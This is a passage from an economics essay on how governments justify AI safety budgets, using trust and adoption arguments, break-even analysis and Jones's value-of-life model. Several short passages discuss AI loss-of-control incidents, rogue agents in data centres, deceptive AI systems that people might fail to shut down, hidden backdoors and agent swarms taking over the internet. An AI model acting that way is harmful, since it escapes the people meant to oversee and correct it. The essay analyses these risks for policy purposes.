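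The accident probably made things worse. Companies dropped nine planned plants soon afterwards, according to Time. By 1983 they had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 per cent of the capacity they had ordered. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* attributes this to both the industry's finances and "fierce public pushback". The accident may also have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, but this is hard to test because companies ordered only two reactors in 1978, which gives little basis for estimating how many they would have ordered without the accident.

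Meeting safety concerns did slow nuclear power well before 1979, without a major accident or a customer boycott. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns stretched the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. AI safety spending could shorten the wait before a hospital can install a new system if it made tests cheaper and faster, or lengthen the wait if it added more tests.

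The comparison is limited because a company can cancel an AI subscription this month and resume it next year. Distrust could therefore reduce AI use faster than it reduced reactor orders, and the effect could also fade faster.

### Does assurance change what people do?

The second premise is that safety spending reduces distrust and accidents. Most of the available research on whether it reduces distrust concerns labels and certificates, which show buyers that someone has checked a product.

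Studies disagree on whether labels raise trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors (2025)*, a study of programs that give investment advice, reviews earlier experiments. One from 2008 found that labels had no effect on trust, and one from 2024 found the same for AI certification labels. Research on online shops found that a seal of approval raised trust and eased customers' worries. Other work proposes that a label raises trust in a system that seems fairly untrustworthy, but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough.

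People also have to trust whoever issues the label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap (2025)*, many participants liked the idea of a central body producing AI labels, but one doubted that he could rely on something so specific, and another thought that users should do the certifying. A label from a reputable government institute might therefore achieve more than a company's own.

All these results are about trust, but the growth argument needs evidence about adoption. In a proper test, researchers would offer similar firms the same AI product, give half of them the results of an independent safety check, and count how many in each group bought it and still used it a year later. Neither the surveys nor the label experiments do this. Government-funded testing could plausibly have raised AI adoption, particularly in regulated industries where a buyer must show that a product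 is secure, but this remains a guess.

Safety spending has a more direct effect on accidents. During the PHP emergency, experts at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to contain the damage. Such work can keep a hospital's computers running. Its value depends on how many failures it prevents, which is hard to measure because prevented failures leave no record.

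### From wider use to higher output

According to Koopman, the Treasury cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade. Compounded over ten years, that would make output per worker about 4 to 14 per cent higher. Even the low end would be a large gain for the UK, where productivity grew by a little over 2 per cent last year, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026).

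Firms' own reports are less impressive so far. Of the AI users in DSIT's survey, 75 per cent reported a more productive workforce, but 77 per cent had seen no change in revenue and only 12 per cent had seen an increase. A firm may do the same work in fewer hours without selling more, and national output rises only if people use the saved hours to produce something else. The survey dates from early 2025, when 7 per cent of AI users had tried agents, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

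The OECD's range covers the gains from AI as a whole, but a safety programme's return includes only the gains that would not have happened without it. If distrust is a real obstacle for one firm in six, and a safety programme persuades a tenth of those firms to adopt AI, it adds fewer than two adopters per hundred firms. Those firms may also gain less than average, because the keenest users tend to adopt first.

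The fourth premise has the least support. If most firms lack a use for AI, or the skills to use it, examples and training seem likely to raise adoption more than model testing would. techUK, whose members sell technology, points out that none of the Budget's £128 million for adoption helps firms with the upfront cost of AI. Government plans for independent checks of AI products, a kind of safety work that buyers would see, also have no dedicated funding. Giving £165 million to biosecurity while leaving those plans without a budget makes more sense if the main purpose is security than if the Treasury fully accepts the trust argument.

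A defender of the growth argument can answer that public money is best spent on work nobody else will fund. A firm that trains its staff keeps much of the benefit, so a training grant may replace money the firm would have spent anyway. Kraprayoon argues that the market will neglect research into unexpected model capabilities because it costs a lot and brings in little revenue in the short term. This is a good case for funding the research publicly, but it doesn't show that the research raises output more than training would, since neglected work may still add little to growth.

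### Bigger institutes for Australia and the United States

Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 with A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposes up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times as much. The article also gives two ways an institute could help growth that the British documents mostly leave out. It could advise officials who, without expert help, may regulate too harshly and stifle a new industry. A strong institute could also attract companies that test and certify AI, since they tend to gather in countries with respected institutions.

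The first route is believable, though an expert institute could just as well find dangers that call for stricter rules. The second largely transfers gains from one country to another. If a testing company opens in Sydney instead of London, Australia gains at Britain's expense, and if every country expands its institute for this reason, the advantage disappears. The article also cites an estimate that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but does not estimate how much of that depends on the institute.

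For the United States, IFP wants to raise the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, from $15 million to $84 million. It calls this "an exceptional return on investment for US national security" and notes that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35A fighter aircraft. The usual formula for a return is

return = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost.

IFP gives the cost in detail, including about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, but puts no dollar figure on the benefit. It could not have used a market price, because national security is a public good that nobody sells.

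An analyst could fill the gap by estimating how much people would pay for the added security, or the losses it would avoid, as RAND does in its work on net benefits. The analyst could also compare CAISI with other defence spending. To use the F-35 comparison this way, the analyst would need to know how much security one more aircraft would add to a large fleet. It may well be little, which would favour IFP, but prices alone cannot settle this. Similarly, the Australian article's description of A$100 million as a "rounding error" in an A$735 billion budget shows that the programme is affordable, but not that it is worth funding.

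IFP estimates that a limited centre, able to run basic tests and draft basic standards, would cost $26 million a year, close to the administration's request for fiscal 2027. The next $58 million would pay for more frequent and thorough testing, joint work with the intelligence agencies and a larger role in setting international standards. The first $26 million is easier to defend. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. A basic capacity to test such models and warn other agencies would address part of that problem, although access also depends on the companies' consent.

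IFP's breakdown also shows that the security argument supports funding for tests of biological and cyber capabilities, monitoring of foreign models, and searches for hidden backdoors. It would justify little spending on a chatbot's everyday reliability, which would be a high priority under the growth argument.

### Trust without safety

A government that wants people to use AI may find it cheaper to raise their trust than to make AI safer. If the tipping-point research is right, labels work best on systems that people have some reason to doubt. An institute judged by public confidence would also have a motive to hide bad news. If it discovered that criminals could easily take over a popular AI assistant, publishing the finding would protect users but might reduce AI use that year, which would count as a failure if the institute were judged by adoption.

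Supporters can reply that false reassurance lasts only until the next accident, so a government that cares about growth over a decade should want trust to depend on real safety. This argument holds for common failures, such as wrong answers to customers, because people soon notice them. But it is weak for rare disasters, since an unsafe system may run for years before anything goes wrong.

A better aim would be for trust to match performance, so that people rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. Some distrust is useful. In DSIT's survey, 84 per cent of firms using AI said that people did at least some work on its output or checked it. Persuading these firms to stop checking would raise measured productivity at first but let more errors through.

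### Measures that slow AI down

The growth argument favours safety work that helps companies release AI sooner or sell more of it. It counts against pauses, licences and limits on computing power, because these delay output. The British package contains tests, standards, defences and emergency response, but no money for slowing development. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC that he rejected both those who say "let's not build it" and those who would leave AI to "tech barons", LBC reports. In Gan's model, however, AI companies gained far more protection from slowing down than from extra safety spending. If that is right, governments that rely on the growth argument may rule out the most effective measure without considering it.

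Economic growth can sometimes justify delaying a new AI system. Suppose a three-month delay costs £1 billion in output, but the extra testing cuts the chance of a £50 billion infrastructure failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The delay prevents £2 billion in expected losses, twice what it costs. But the government must believe the probabilities, and officials can count lost sales more easily than failures that never happened. American and Chinese companies also do most of the advanced development, and a delay in Britain alone would barely slow them.

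Growth calculations also work poorly when the possible loss is extinction, because no output would remain to be measured and lost national income would not be the main harm. A funder such as Coefficient Giving, which wants to prevent catastrophe for its own sake, can support a slowdown in AI development without showing that it would bring an economic return.

### The post-growth critique

Post-growth economists hold that rich countries should aim for well-being, equality and a stable environment instead of rising national output. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They reject the premise of the growth argument and see the pursuit of growth as a cause of the danger that safety spending is supposed to reduce.

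They give three reasons. Companies competing for profit and market share have an incentive to move fast and neglect safety. Savings from greater efficiency tend to encourage more production, so AI could increase the use of energy and materials even if it makes each factory cleaner. People in an economy devoted to endless growth might also build that goal into their most powerful AI systems, which could then pursue it at humanity's expense.

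The first reason is well founded, since several economic models of AI races support a similar conclusion without relying on post-growth ideas. The last reason is much weaker. Developers do not train AI systems to maximise national output, and O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how an economy's aims would become those of an AI system. An AI system could also acquire dangerous goals in a country with no growth.

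Their remedies would change what a safety budget pays for. They propose limits on the energy or computing power AI may use, non-profit or public ownership of the leading AI companies, and a preference for AI tools that people direct over agents that act alone. They would also have AI aim for "enough" on several measures at once, such as health, equality and carbon emissions, instead of maximizing one. That might prevent some extreme outcomes, but it would not solve the technical problem of making a system accept the limits people set.

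Those who favour growth can reply that it pays for hospitals, research and the safety institutes themselves. This reply does not fully answer a more moderate criticism by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking EU AI policy*. They object that governments subsidise AI companies in the name of growth and competitiveness while promising the public little in return, and that growth does not guarantee that the gains are shared fairly. A government could accept their point, attach conditions to its subsidies and still want the economy to grow.

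The hardest problem for the post-growth proposal is rivalry between states. Removing the profit motive would relieve one pressure to build AI quickly, but a government that feared a foreign military lead would still have a reason to race. O'Neill and colleagues suggest bringing AI development under an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That could reduce the danger if the main military powers joined, but they also have the most to lose by giving up a lead.

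## Break-even analysis of the losses that safety would avoid

A government can also justify safety spending by the damage it prevents, whether or not the spending increases trust in AI. Officials must then put a value on the damage that was avoided.

### How officials value harm that does not happen

British officials appraise public spending with the Green Book, a Treasury manual. US agencies follow two circulars from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, A-94 for spending programmes and A-4 for regulations. Officials in both countries start from a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the new measure.

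The baseline for AI safety should include the work companies would do anyway. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 20 per cent today, but changes that AI companies are already making will bring it down to 12 per cent. Only reductions below 12 per cent then count as benefits of a public programme.

Officials next estimate the expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. A 12 per cent yearly chance of a £10 billion incident gives an expected loss of £1.2 billion a year. This figure is an average, and most years would have no loss. A government that faces many unrelated risks can plan around an average more safely than a company that one bad year would bankrupt.

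Discounting then gives later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of d a year, £100 of losses avoided in n years counts today as

£100 ÷ (1 + d)^n.

The UK Treasury set its standard discount rate at 3.5 per cent in 2003 and kept it in the Green Book's 2022 edition, with lower rates after the first 30 years. At 3.5 per cent, £100 in ten years counts as £71 today. In the US, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses both 3 and 7 per cent. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that used 2 per cent, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated. The 1992 version of Circular A-94 uses 7 per cent, at which $100 in ten years counts as $51 today. At the same rate, $100 in a century counts as about 12 cents, which is one reason people argue over how much weight to give future generations.

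One of the 3.5 percentage points in the British discount rate allows for the chance that some disaster will wipe out a programme's benefits or change them beyond recognition. The rate treats that chance as outside the programme's control, which makes sense for a new road, but a programme to prevent AI disasters might lower it.

Lost sales can be priced, and deaths can be priced using the value of a statistical life, but some effects, such as a loss of faith in elections, are hard to price credibly. British officials describe these unpriced effects alongside the priced ones, so that ministers can judge whether they would change the decision. Under Circular A-4, a US agency can instead use break-even analysis, which means working out how large the unpriced benefits would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for counter-terrorism rules,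 because it could estimate what the rules would cost but not how often terrorists would attack.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a safety programme costs C and gives protection for T years. In each year there is a probability p of an incident that costs L. If the programme prevents a share r of the expected losses, then

losses avoided = r × p × L × T.

The programme breaks even when the losses avoided equal C. Dividing by p × L × T gives the share it has to prevent:

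required risk reduction = C ÷ (p × L × T).

In a hypothetical example, a government spends a total of $10 billion on a safety programme. Without the programme, there is a 20 per cent chance of a $50 billion incident in each of the next ten years. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over the decade, so the programme must prevent 10 per cent of that loss to break even without discounting. The next table shows results for other inputs. The discounted rows assume that the government spends the money at the start and that any loss comes at the end of a year.

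| Change to the example | Expected loss over ten years | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 10% |
| Discount rate of 3.5% | $83 billion | 12% |
| Discount rate of 7% | $70 billion | 14% |
| No protection for the first three years | $70 billion that the programme could affect | 14% |
| Companies' own work lowers the yearly chance to 12% | $60 billion | 17% |
| Incident costs $13 billion | $26 billion | 38% |
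| Yearly chance of 2% | $10 billion | 100% |
| Incident costs $500 billion | $1,000 billion | 1% |
| Yearly chance of 2%, incident costs $500 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

Discounting affects the required reduction much less than the probability and size of the loss do. It would have no effect if the government spread its spending evenly over the same ten years, because costs and benefits would then shrink by the same proportion. It matters more for slow research. If the programme gave no protection for three years and the discount rate was 7 per cent, the required reduction would rise to 23 per cent.

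The formula also assumes that incidents can recur. A 20 per cent yearly chance over ten years means two incidents on average, each costing $50 billion. Suppose instead that the first incident led to precautions that ruled out a second. The chance of an incident in the decade would be 89 per cent, so the expected loss would be about $45 billion. To save $10 billion of that, the programme would have to cut the yearly chance from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, a reduction of 44 per cent. The cut has to be this large because a smaller one would too often only delay the incident by a few years.

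As with the growth return, passing the test is not enough if another use of the money would do more good.

### What an AI incident might cost

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger tried to put realistic numbers on the losses in a 2025 report for RAND, a US research organisation. RAND describes the approach as asking what must be true for preventing, reducing or responding to AI risks to be worth the cost. They had no record of large AI disasters, so they used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies. Their scenarios range from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

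One of the best analogies is a 2024 incident that did not involve AI. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. If one such incident happened every five years, the $10 billion programme would have to prevent 38 per cent of the worldwide losses to break even. If the government counted only a $5 billion loss to US firms, the programme would have to prevent all of it. Justifying a programme of that size therefore requires incidents that are much worse or more frequent.

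Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on a public debate website, presents a break-even study of a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. The study examines whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Using a range is the right approach because changing one input can alter the result substantially.

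Visitors to the page can vote on a statement that such an investment is a risky gamble because there is too little evidence of tangible benefits. A break-even figure gives both sides something specific to argue about. If the investment needs to prevent 10 per cent of losses to break even, critics have to explain why it would prevent less, and supporters have to name the work that would prevent more.

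### Coming second with fewer accidents

Jackson's 2026 paper applies the idea of avoided losses to competition between countries. It points out that the first country to reach some level of AI capability would receive the benefits gradually, over many years, and would have to pay for accidents along the way. The country's advantage therefore depends on its net benefit after those costs. Governments usually describe AI as a race that the first country to reach that level wins.

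He expects accidents to continue whatever anyone does to prevent them. His reasoning comes from Charles Perrow, who studied failures in nuclear plants, aircraft and other complicated systems. Perrow argued that small faults in such systems can combine in ways no designer foresaw. If the parts also depend closely on each other and work fast, the failure spreads before operators understand it. Perrow called these failures "normal accidents". AI agents act quickly, and companies are connecting them to systems that already had this weakness.

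Jackson describes four possible futures between extraordinary abundance and human extinction. The benefits of AI are large in all of them, and only the costs differ.

| Future | What AI accidents are like | What resilience could do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Mostly cheap and confined to one firm | Protect profits and market position |
| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent, costing nearly as much as AI brings in | Let a country that starts late pull ahead |
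| Small net cost | Frequent major disruption that spreads across industries and borders | Turn a yearly loss into a small gain |
| Significant net cost | Close to catastrophic and repeated, though short of extinction | Decide which firms and countries survive |

In his illustration, the country that comes second eventually overtakes the winner, though its accident costs are only 5 per cent lower. To use invented numbers, suppose AI brings the winner $100 billion a year in benefits and $95 billion in accident costs, a net gain of $5 billion. A rival gets the same technology ten years later, when the winner is $50 billion ahead. The rival's accident costs are 5 per cent lower, at $90.25 billion, so it gains $9.75 billion a year and catches up about ten and a half years after getting the technology.

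The result depends heavily on accident costs being almost as large as benefits. If accidents cost the winner $20 billion a year instead of $95 billion, the rival would save $1 billion a year from the same 5 per cent advantage and would need 800 years to make up for its late start. Discounting also helps the winner, whose gains come earlier. In the first example, the rival catches up about six years later at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, and never does at 7 per cent.

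In the first example, the precautions save the rival $4.75 billion a year, so they are worth having only if they cost less than that. Jackson's paper is a useful corrective to the idea of a sprint because it shows that resilience could matter more than being first. But Jackson doesn't estimate the cost of resilience or the probability of each future, so the paper doesn't show that this is likely.

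He has other reasons for thinking a latecomer could do well. It can learn from the leader's mistakes, and it does not have to repay the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that US investors are putting into development. But it may still suffer from accidents that begin in the leading country. In the worst future, a country that made little use of AI would suffer that harm without any benefits to offset it.

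The US and Chinese strategies that Jackson reviews include measures against AI risk but do not treat the ability to manage it as a national advantage. Matheny, also of RAND, testified to the House science committee that a major AI accident in the United States could destroy the country's lead. That loss would require a strong public or political reaction, whereas Jackson's argument relies only on the direct costs of accidents.

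### Probabilities that nobody knows

Critics can object that the probabilities in all these calculations are made up. Even insurers struggle to price the risk, because the threats are new and there is little evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*.

People in the industry disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Many insiders expect a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea "far-fetched".

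Break-even analysis partly answers the complaint, because officials can solve for the probability instead of assuming it:

required yearly probability = C ÷ (r × L × T).

Suppose the $10 billion programme would prevent a tenth of the losses from a $200 billion attack. Over ten years, it breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 5 per cent. Officials only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 5 per cent, which is easier than deciding whether Amodei or Notch is right about the exact risk, although officials may still disagree.

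The figure of "a tenth of the losses" is also a guess. If the programme prevented only a fortieth, the required probability would be 20 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists complains in its *Research Agenda* that the US research field cannot answer basic questions about what its funding produces, for whom and how soon. The effects of rules and laws are no clearer. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US-based experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because the effectiveness of the available measures was so uncertain. Solving for the probability therefore still leaves a guess in another part of the formula, though that guess may be easier to study.

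Officials can rely less on either guess if they choose measures that would be useful anyway. One of the tests Fist, Khan and colleagues use in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the AI risks it addresses prove unlikely. If fewer ordinary cyberattacks would save $6 billion of the $10 billion, the AI benefits have to cover only the remaining $4 billion, and the required reduction in the original example falls from 10 to 4 per cent. This seems to be the best reply to the complaint about invented numbers, but it works only for measures with such side benefits.

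### When rare extremes dominate the total

Expected loss is a sensible guide if ordinary incidents account for most of it. Suppose a $1 billion incident happens once a year on average, a $10 billion incident once every hundred years, and a $100 billion incident once every ten thousand years. They add $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million respectively to the yearly expected loss, so an analyst can ignore the $100 billion incident.

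Now suppose an incident ten times as large is only five times as rare. The $1 billion incidents still add $1 billion a year, but the $10 billion ones add $2 billion, the $100 billion ones $4 billion and the $1 trillion ones $8 billion. The total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger disasters, and most of it comes from events that nobody has seen. Statisticians call such losses fat-tailed.

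The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected harm from a catastrophe can be infinite in a cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem. The analysis then implies that society should give up almost everything it has for a tiny reduction in the risk. The result depends on two claims. First, when data are scarce, estimates of how bad things could get have fat tails, because there is too little evidence to rule out the extremes. Second, an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and in the standard formulas its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Weitzman was writing about climate change, but he also listed runaway computer systems as a possible catastrophe.

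William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions. People accept small risks of death for modest gains, so they do not behave as if catastrophe were infinitely bad. Limiting the possible loss also makes the total finite. Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary, but said the answer would then depend largely on where the analyst set it.

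Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer is useless in practice, but Weitzman's last point, that the estimate depends on the largest loss included, is hard to dispute. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is $7 billion a year if the analysis counts only incidents of up to $100 billion, and $15 billion if it also counts the trillion-dollar incidents. If the limit is high enough, almost any safety programme breaks even, and the method can no longer help a government choose between programmes.

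One reasonable response is to use break-even analysis for incidents up to a stated size and to argue about extreme disasters separately. Jackson similarly studies only the futures between the extremes, but warns that this is not a reason to ignore the extremes. The economist Charles Jones addresses the extremes directly by valuing the lives at stake. He concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its national income a year on reducing AI risk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

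### Who bears the harm

Total losses don't show who suffers them. Jackson deliberately leaves out distribution within a country, and notes that even in his best future, some people might receive the benefits while others bear the costs. A country could therefore win his long race and still leave many of its people worse off.

The same problem affects ordinary budgets. Suppose two measures cost the same, but one would prevent £120 million of losses to wealthy shareholders and the other £100 million of losses to households on half the median income. The first comes out ahead in a simple break-even analysis, although the households would find their losses much harder to bear.

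Officials can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. Under a method in the 2022 Green Book, a pound lost by someone on half the median income counts as about £2.50. The households' £100 million would then count as £250 million, and the second measure would rank above the first. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, US agencies describe the effects on different groups separately and leave the judgement to decision-makers. Either approach is better than a single unweighted total, but both require officials to know who would be harmed, which they often won't know for a new kind of AI accident.

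### Why the method favours response and infrastructure

Incident response is unusually easy to justify with the break-even formula. Suppose a response team costs $200 million over ten years, and outages cost $5 billion each and happen once every five years on average. The expected loss over the ten years is $10 billion, so the team has to prevent 2 per cent of it to break even. If each outage lasts ten days and its cost builds up evenly, the team pays for itself by restoring service about five hours sooner each time. Engineers can test in an exercise whether that is realistic.

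Many of the measures that Jackson recommends are practical in this way. Companies can limit how many actions an AI agent takes in an hour, so that a mistaken order for one part does not become thousands of orders. Power and telephone companies can keep manual controls that work without AI. Data centres can learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without disconnecting everyone else. These measures work whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system acting on its own, so nobody has to identify the culprit before limiting the damage.

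Public money has a clear role here because damage spreads between companies. A company that connects a badly controlled agent to a shared network puts others at risk, and a careful company may see little point in protecting itself if other companies' failures will disable it anyway. Companies share power grids and communications networks, so protecting those networks limits losses for many of them at once.

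Emergency services would also need to prepare. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for comprehensive emergency protocols for when people lose control of an AI system. Firefighters may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, as Jackson notes, but cutting off a data centre that might be the source of a rogue agent is a much harder legal and technical question. Settling that question in advance would cost little compared with a long outage.

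Research on whether people could shut down a deceptive AI system is much harder to justify with break-even analysis. Analysts have no record of past outages to estimate its savings from, its benefits may be a decade away and discounted accordingly, and the disasters it is meant to prevent are often left out of the total losses. Better emergency response cannot replace this research, because a response team can only limit a disaster if people are still able to respond.

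## Valuing lives in money to set the safety budget

Break-even analysis can include disasters that kill people if officials put a money value on the deaths. US agencies do this for road crashes and air pollution, using the value of a statistical life. Economists have applied the same figure to extinction risk from AI, using an economic method to value survival.

### Where the $10 million comes from

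Economists mostly infer the monetary value of a life from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. For every 10,000 people who take the riskier job, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and one more worker dies on average, so the workers have in effect accepted $10 million per death. Researchers also study what people pay for safer cars and smoke alarms, or ask in surveys what they would pay to reduce a risk of death.

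Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, gives the theory behind the wage method. If a worker dies with probability π and otherwise gets satisfaction u(w) from a wage w, the job is worth (1 − π) × u(w) to her. For a small increase in π to leave her no worse off, her pay has to rise at the rate

value of a statistical life = u(w) ÷ u′(w),

where u(w) is what she would lose by dying and u′(w) is the satisfaction she gets from one more dollar. The ratio is high for people who enjoy their lives and have little use for extra money, so it rises with income. Lashkari cites estimates that it rises by between 0.5 and 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income.

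### From one life to a national budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US output per person (about $85,000 a year). Because the money would protect all the years a person has left, Jones spreads the payment over one or two decades and gets roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

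Jones finds a precedent in Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. He admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount.

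The arithmetic so far gives the value of removing the risk completely. To find out how much to spend when money removes only some of it, Jones models one selfish person who stands for everyone:

1. The person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c = y − x.
2. AI then kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises.
3. If it doesn't, the person enjoys the rest of a life worth V, which a factor β discounts slightly because it lies in the future.

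The person chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as it would have done as consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones then defines the effectiveness of spending as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, or −δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x). Putting that into the previous equation and rearranging gives

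x ÷ c = effectiveness × δ(x) × βV ÷ (u′(c) × c).

If s is the share of income that goes on safety, x ÷ c is the same as s ÷ (1 − s). The last term is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. So

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones takes what he considers low values for the other two terms, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent:

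0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The formula balances the cost of extra spending against its benefit. At 1.8 per cent, each person pays about $1,000. Paying 1 per cent more would cost another $10 and would lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level, or one chance in a million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10.

### What the full model recommends

The 1.8 per cent is only a rough guide, because effectiveness changes as spending grows. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, cutting the total risk to 0.75 per cent. With these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows how this budget changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

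| Change to the baseline | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
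| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent.

The runs that recommend nothing combine a small risk with spending that barely works. Jones's condition for spending nothing is approximately

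ξ × T × WTP < 1.

- ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate.
- T is the number of years before the risk arrives.
- WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP.

In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and WTP is 0.6, so the product is 3 and spending is worthwhile. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, the product would fall below 1.

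These results hardly changed between drafts. The January 2025 version has the same baseline and simulation figures, but Jones called spending at least 1.8 per cent "likely optimal" in that version and softened this to "could be optimal" in March. He repeated the simulation results in August. Jones keeps his main conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. One per cent is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

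### One year of sacrifice or ten

The baseline result looks wrong when converted into dollars. A budget of 15.8 per cent of GDP costs about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over the ten years. It lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life, so people would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

The cause seems to be mismatched time periods. Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when weighing it against the value of survival. If the model counted all ten years of lost consumption, T would drop out of the condition for spending nothing. The product in the baseline would then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget would be zero. The simpler estimate of 1.8 per cent would become a single payment, equal to about 0.18 per cent a year for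 a decade.

By a rough recalculation, the best budget would also be zero in most of the simulated runs. A large budget would then be justified only if the risk were higher than Jones assumed, or cheaper to reduce. With his other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the best budget is around 8 per cent of GDP a year. Five per cent is the lower of the median estimates Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers, though those estimates were not specifically for the next decade.

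A break-even calculation avoids most of these difficulties. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A safety programme costing $100 billion therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by

$100 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000. Jones said in August that a budget of this size was straightforward to justify. Under his baseline assumptions, though, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 100,000. IFP's proposed $84 million a year for CAISI, the US testing centre, would have to lower the risk by 1 in 40 million. The value of life therefore gives strong support to budgets several times today's, and much less certain support to budgets measured in whole percentage points of GDP.

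### Paying to be rid of the risk

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider not building it. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner choosing for all of humanity would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. If people stay in charge, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year, because human decisions limit growth. If AI takes over and continues to act in humanity's interest, growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

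The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. Growiec and Prettner measure satisfaction with the formula

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

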